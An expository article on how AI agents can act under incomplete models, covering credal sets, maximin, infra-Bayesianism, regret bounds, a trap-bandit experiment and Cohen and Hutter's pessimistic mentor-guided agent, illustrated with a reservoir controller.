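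Neither approach determines how much probability to reserve for possibilities nobody has mentioned yet. In a 2017 extension of their theory, Karni and Vierø let an agent assign a probability to discovering an outcome it can't yet describe. To use that probability in a decision, the agent must also judge how good or bad the outcome would be.

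## How should an agent act on a model it knows to be incomplete?

An agent often has to act before it can fill a gap in its model. Standard decision theory requires a single probability for each outcome, but if the reservoir controller's records contain no snowy winters, it has no good basis for choosing that probability. It could instead keep a range of probabilities and choose an action that does acceptably well across the range.

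### Planning for the worst case in a range

Under Knightian uncertainty, an agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. A credal set represents this uncertainty as a set of probability distributions that the agent considers possible. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) helped establish this way of describing beliefs.

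Suppose an engineer tells the controller that there is snow on the hills, and all it can say is that the chance of a flood this week is between 10 and 50 per cent. It can keep the lake full or lower it, with these rewards:

| | No flood | Flood | Average reward over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the lake full | 100 | 0 | 50 to 90 |
| Lower the lake | 70 | 60 | 65 to 69 |

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from a set of axioms. Under this rule, an agent chooses the action whose worst-case average, called the lower expectation, is highest. The lower expectation is 50 for keeping the lake full and 65 for lowering it, so the controller lowers the lake. A Bayesian who settled on a 20 per cent chance of a flood would keep the lake full, expecting 80 from doing so and 68 from lowering it.

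Credal sets are convex, so they include every weighted average of their members. Including these averages doesn't affect the maximin choice, because an average of several distributions can't give a lower expected reward than the worst of them.

### Sticking to a plan

The maximin rule can cause trouble when an agent learns something halfway through a plan. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the 2020 post that introduced infra-Bayesianism, gives an example. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for which:

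- In Copy, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails. When the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads. Before the toss, its average reward then depends on what it plans to say if the coin shows heads:

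| Answer to heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the agent can't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows.

If the coin shows heads and the agent forgets that it could have shown tails, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. This agent is not dynamically consistent, which would require that new information never give it a reason to depart from the plan it made for that situation.

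The solution is to keep track of what the agent would have earned if the coin had shown tails. Instead of a plain probability distribution, the agent stores an affine measure for each environment. For a reward function f, this gives the value

a(f) = λ · E[f] + b,

where E[f] is the expected reward under the environment's distribution, λ is a weight and b is an offset. At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0. When the coin shows heads, λ falls to 0.5 in both environments, because each gave heads a probability of one half. The offset rises to 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, which is the average reward that the agent's plan would have earned from tails.

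Saying "tails" is now worth 0.5 · 0 + 0.5, or 0.5, in Copy and 0.5 · 1 + 0.25, or 0.75, in Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. These values are the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps its plan. The full rule then rescales the values, which doesn't change their order.

If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayesian updating. Otherwise, the update depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done in the other case, neither of which affects a Bayesian update. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, who developed most of the theory, told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form. Infra-Bayesianism combines the rule with the theory of learning agents.

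### Hypotheses about part of the world

A Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or law, may describe only part of the world. For example, the law "every even-numbered bit is 0" doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits. The law corresponds to the set of all environments in which it holds, and the agent plans for the worst of them.

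The agent could instead average over everything the law leaves open, but Kosoy explained to Filan that this would make it an ordinary Bayesian again. A Bayesian's mistakes about one part of the world can spoil its beliefs about another. Suppose 90 per cent of the even-numbered bits are 1, and so are 90 per cent of the odd-numbered ones. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B is right about the odd bits but gives the even ones only a 70 per cent chance of being 1. For each pair of bits, A's KL divergence from the truth is 0.37 and B's is 0.12. A Bayesian with these two hypotheses therefore settles on B and gets the even bits wrong. The law "90 per cent of the even bits are 1, and the odd bits can be anything" avoids this problem, because no sequence of odd bits can count against it.

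*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities give a fairly good description of the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but only a set of distributions can describe the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier.

They define regret relative to a law. Let V be the best average reward per step that the agent could guarantee if it knew only that the law was true. Over T steps,

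regret = T · V − the agent's expected total reward,

in the worst environment that the law allows. Several laws can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them does about as well as the most favourable true law promises. For example, one law might guarantee the controller 60 points a week if it lowers the lake, and another might guarantee 75 if it keeps the lake full. If both are true, the controller must eventually average about 75.

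Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can achieve this in several settings. In one, the agent repeats a task T times in an environment with S states and A actions, and each attempt lasts H steps. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

H · √(S³AT).

The bound on average regret per attempt therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of attempts. With a hundred times as many attempts, it falls to a tenth of its value, whereas an earlier bound would have fallen only to about a fifth. However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

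### What the guarantee assumes

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to deal with environments that an agent doesn't or can't consider possible when it starts learning. This is true in a limited sense, because the agent doesn't need a complete description of its environment, but at least one of the agent's laws must be true.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that the guarantee also covers only the total reward. Suppose the controller has learned that leaving a valve open wastes 5 points a day, and its best law guarantees 50 points a day in the worst weather. In good weather it could earn 80, or 75 with the valve open. Since 75 is still above 50, it would have no regret despite knowingly making a mistake. Low regret rules out such mistakes only if the agent's laws account for most of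 the extra reward that good conditions bring.

A commenter on the post replies that a sensible algorithm would open the valve only to test a plausible hypothesis that doing so would help, and that every learner has to run such tests. The author agrees that some exploration is unavoidable, but still finds it odd that good weather could remove the guarantee that an agent will act on a lesson it has already learned.

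Neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good answer to traps, which are actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose that in one world, opening the left gate on the first day destroys the dam and opening the right gate makes it permanently safe, while in another world the effects are reversed. No policy has low regret in both worlds. Theorems about learning therefore usually assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes.

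### The trap-bandit experiment

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the extreme points of its set of affine measures, because one of these always gives the worst case and updating never creates new extreme points. When they gave it a single affine measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments.

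The main test is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The published regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of disaster on each pull of that arm. At that rate, each pull of the 0.7 arm scores an average of 9.6 points less than a pull of the other arm.

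Both types of agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid better. The Bayesian agents also had a prior probability that the world was risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent treated this as Knightian uncertainty. These are the results for agents that always chose the arm they valued most:

| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
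| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent was as safe as a Bayesian with the right prior. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept pulling the trapped arm, usually until a disaster occurred. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowered its reward. Its regret of 39.6 means that it typically chose the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds, so it earned about 30 points instead of 70.

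This experiment tests the effect of a bad prior rather than a missing law, because every agent's hypotheses included the risky world. The reservoir controller had no hypothesis about snowmelt, so it was worse off than the misinformed Bayesian, which at least recognised the trap after being caught in it.

A second comparison is weaker. The chance of a reward can change every round, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one pair of chances, with each chance at an end of its range. Some of these agents chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a prior spread evenly over the ranges would also have chosen the second.

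Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, and that its regret grows in proportion to time. By contrast, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds that grow with the square root of time, as Appel and Kosoy do. The results are compatible because they measure regret against different standards. Aryal and colleagues compare the agent with someone who knows the true world, so in a safe world its regret grows by 0.4 every round. The theorems' bounds are relative to what a law guarantees. A law that allows both safe and risky worlds guarantees only 0.3 a round, which the agent earns from the worse arm.

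### Robust planning

Engineers planned for worst cases before infra-Bayesianism. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui studied a robust version, in which the agent knows each transition probability only to within some tolerance and plans for the worst values in that range.

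For example, suppose the controller can make room for a storm in two ways. It can operate three gates in turn, all of which must work, or use one slow outlet that works in time with probability 0.7. If each gate works with probability 0.9, the gates look slightly better, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. But if each gate's probability could be as low as 0.85, their worst case is about 0.61. A robust planner therefore uses the outlet, provided the outlet's probability is known exactly.

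This protects an agent from small errors in probabilities it has estimated. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that an agent can't estimate every probability to within a tolerance unless it has already explored the failures it is supposed to avoid. Appel and Kosoy add that most of this research trains agents in a simulator and assumes that the real world stays within a set distance of it. If the simulator omits snow, the real river may be well outside that distance.

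### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a Bayesian posterior over possible worlds. It selects worlds from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If four worlds have probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent and β is 0.95, the agent judges each policy by its worst case in the first three worlds and ignores the fourth.

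Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can let a mentor, such as a human engineer, choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one possible world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It asks if the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

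The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event that the agent's models can recognise, its hypotheses include a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy predicts exactly what the true world does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the worlds the agent plans for. Any action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time on its own is at least

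1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w.

The designer doesn't have to foresee the event, but the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, β must be 0.9999 for the formula to give a probability of 90 per cent, and a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over. The argument also applies to harmless events, so the agent will avoid useful innovations as well as catastrophes.

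The theorem assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. Cohen and Hutter argue that this is a mild assumption if the class of hypotheses contains every world a computer could approximate, but no real agent can compute with such a class. They describe their agent as an ideal that might inspire practical approximations.

### Could a better prior do the same job?

A Bayesian can attribute the disasters in the trap bandit to the prior. Suppose the world is risky with probability α, and each pull of the higher-reward arm in a risky world has a 1 per cent chance of disaster. That arm is then worth an average of 0.7 − 10α per pull, and the other arm is worth 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which should therefore avoid the higher-reward arm whenever α is above 4 per cent. A prior that gave safe and risky worlds equal probability would have made the Bayesian agent about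 as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent, and it would have given up about as much reward in safe worlds.

The problem with the even and odd bits also depends on the prior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. If every even-numbered bit is the same, Solomonoff induction learns this, whether or not a program could generate the odd ones. When the post appeared in 2023, it was still unknown whether Solomonoff induction also learns the right frequency when the even bits are random.

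*On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* shows more generally that, for any prediction method, some Bayesian predictor has a total loss that exceeds the method's by at most an amount proportional to the logarithm of the number of observations. A Bayesian predictor with a broad enough prior can therefore predict very well but, as with Solomonoff induction, good predictions don't guarantee good actions.

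Exploration doesn't solve the problem when the experiments are dangerous. Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesian agents that explored by Thompson sampling. When these agents had the wrong prior and most worlds were risky, they still met disaster in 64.5 per cent of runs. In a risky world, an agent that pulled the trapped arm 300 times to check whether it was safe would have about a 95 per cent chance of meeting a disaster along the way.

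A broad prior with good exploration can therefore be enough when mistakes do little harm, the prior gives some weight to the truth, and the agent can do the necessary calculations. When these conditions fail, the agent needs either a cautious prior or a cautious decision rule, and someone has to decide how cautious it should be.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An agent that uses maximin ignores how probable the worst case is. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gave up more than half of its possible reward to avoid a trap that existed in only 1 per cent of them. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

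Most worst-case methods therefore limit what counts as possible. Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores the least probable worlds. An infra-Bayesian agent usually considers many laws, with a prior over them, and assumes the worst only about what each law leaves open. If one of its laws says the chance of a flood is at most some low value, and experience supports that law, the agent can act less cautiously. The agent in the trap bandit couldn't do this because its designers had treated the question of whether its world was safe or risky as permanently open.

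One objection to using a set of probabilities is that its limits are as arbitrary as a prior. In the lake example, the controller lowers the lake if the highest probability of a flood in the set is 50 per cent but keeps it full if the highest is 30 per cent. The choice changes at one third, the same threshold as for a Bayesian with a single probability. The controller now has to estimate how probable a flood could be instead of how probable it is, and it may have no better basis for that estimate.

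Data can sometimes supply the limits. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set from several training sets instead of one. If snowy weeks brought floods 10, 18 and 25 per cent of the time in three similar valleys, the controller could use a range of 10 to 25 per cent and keep the lake full. Using data is less arbitrary than inventing the range, but it protects the controller only if its valley resembles the other three.

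The most serious objection is that the guarantee still needs a realizability assumption, namely that at least one of the agent's laws is true. The law "inflow is always within 5 cubic metres a second of the rain formula" was false on the day of the snowmelt flood, just as the formula was. A weaker law, "on dry days, inflow could be anything up to 100", would have been true, and the controller could have included it without any knowledge of snow. Partial hypotheses therefore make the assumption easier to satisfy.

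But the controller benefits from this only if it is vague about the right things. Its forecasts for dry days had always been good, so it had no special reason to doubt them. If it were vague about everything, its law would allow any result from any action, so every action would have the same worst case and the law would give no guidance. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that an agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed laws, and doubts that anyone can show that a realistic agent could hold one. Kosoy argues, however, that a law needs to capture only some simple, useful regularity, which is much less than a complete description of the world.

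### When to look for new data

In many cases, the best response to an incomplete model is to collect a different kind of data. Suppose a snow survey would tell the controller for certain whether a flood is coming. It would then keep the lake full in weeks without a flood and lower it in the others. If p is the chance of a flood, its average reward would be

100 · (1 − p) + 60 · p = 100 − 40p.

For p between 10 and 50 per cent, this is at least 80. Without the survey, the controller can guarantee at most 65, so it should accept a loss of up to 15 points to get the survey. More records from mild winters would be worth nothing, because they wouldn't narrow the range.

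However, maximin can also lead an agent to refuse useful information. If the controller thinks that p could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a flood is certain in its worst case. It earns 60 in that case with or without the survey, so it would give up nothing to get one. The agent in the trap bandit would likewise give up nothing for an inspection that showed which arm had the higher reward. The inspection could raise its reward over 100 rounds from 30 to 70 in a safe world, but it would gain nothing in a risky world, the only case maximin considers. A Bayesian who thought the two worlds equally probable would give up as many as 20 points for the inspection.

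An agent can avoid this problem by not using the worst case to decide whether to seek information. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a random draw from its beliefs when it considers asking the mentor, so its pessimism makes it more willing to ask. It asks less often over time, though, so it can't rely on the mentor to keep pointing out new gaps.

An infra-Bayesian designer could give the controller two separate laws, one that allows any chance of a flood and another that limits it to 10 per cent. If the second law is true, a controller that always lowers the lake earns about 69 points a week, although it could average at least 90 by keeping the lake full. To have low regret for both laws, the controller has to find out whether the second one holds, and snow surveys may let it find out without risking the dam.
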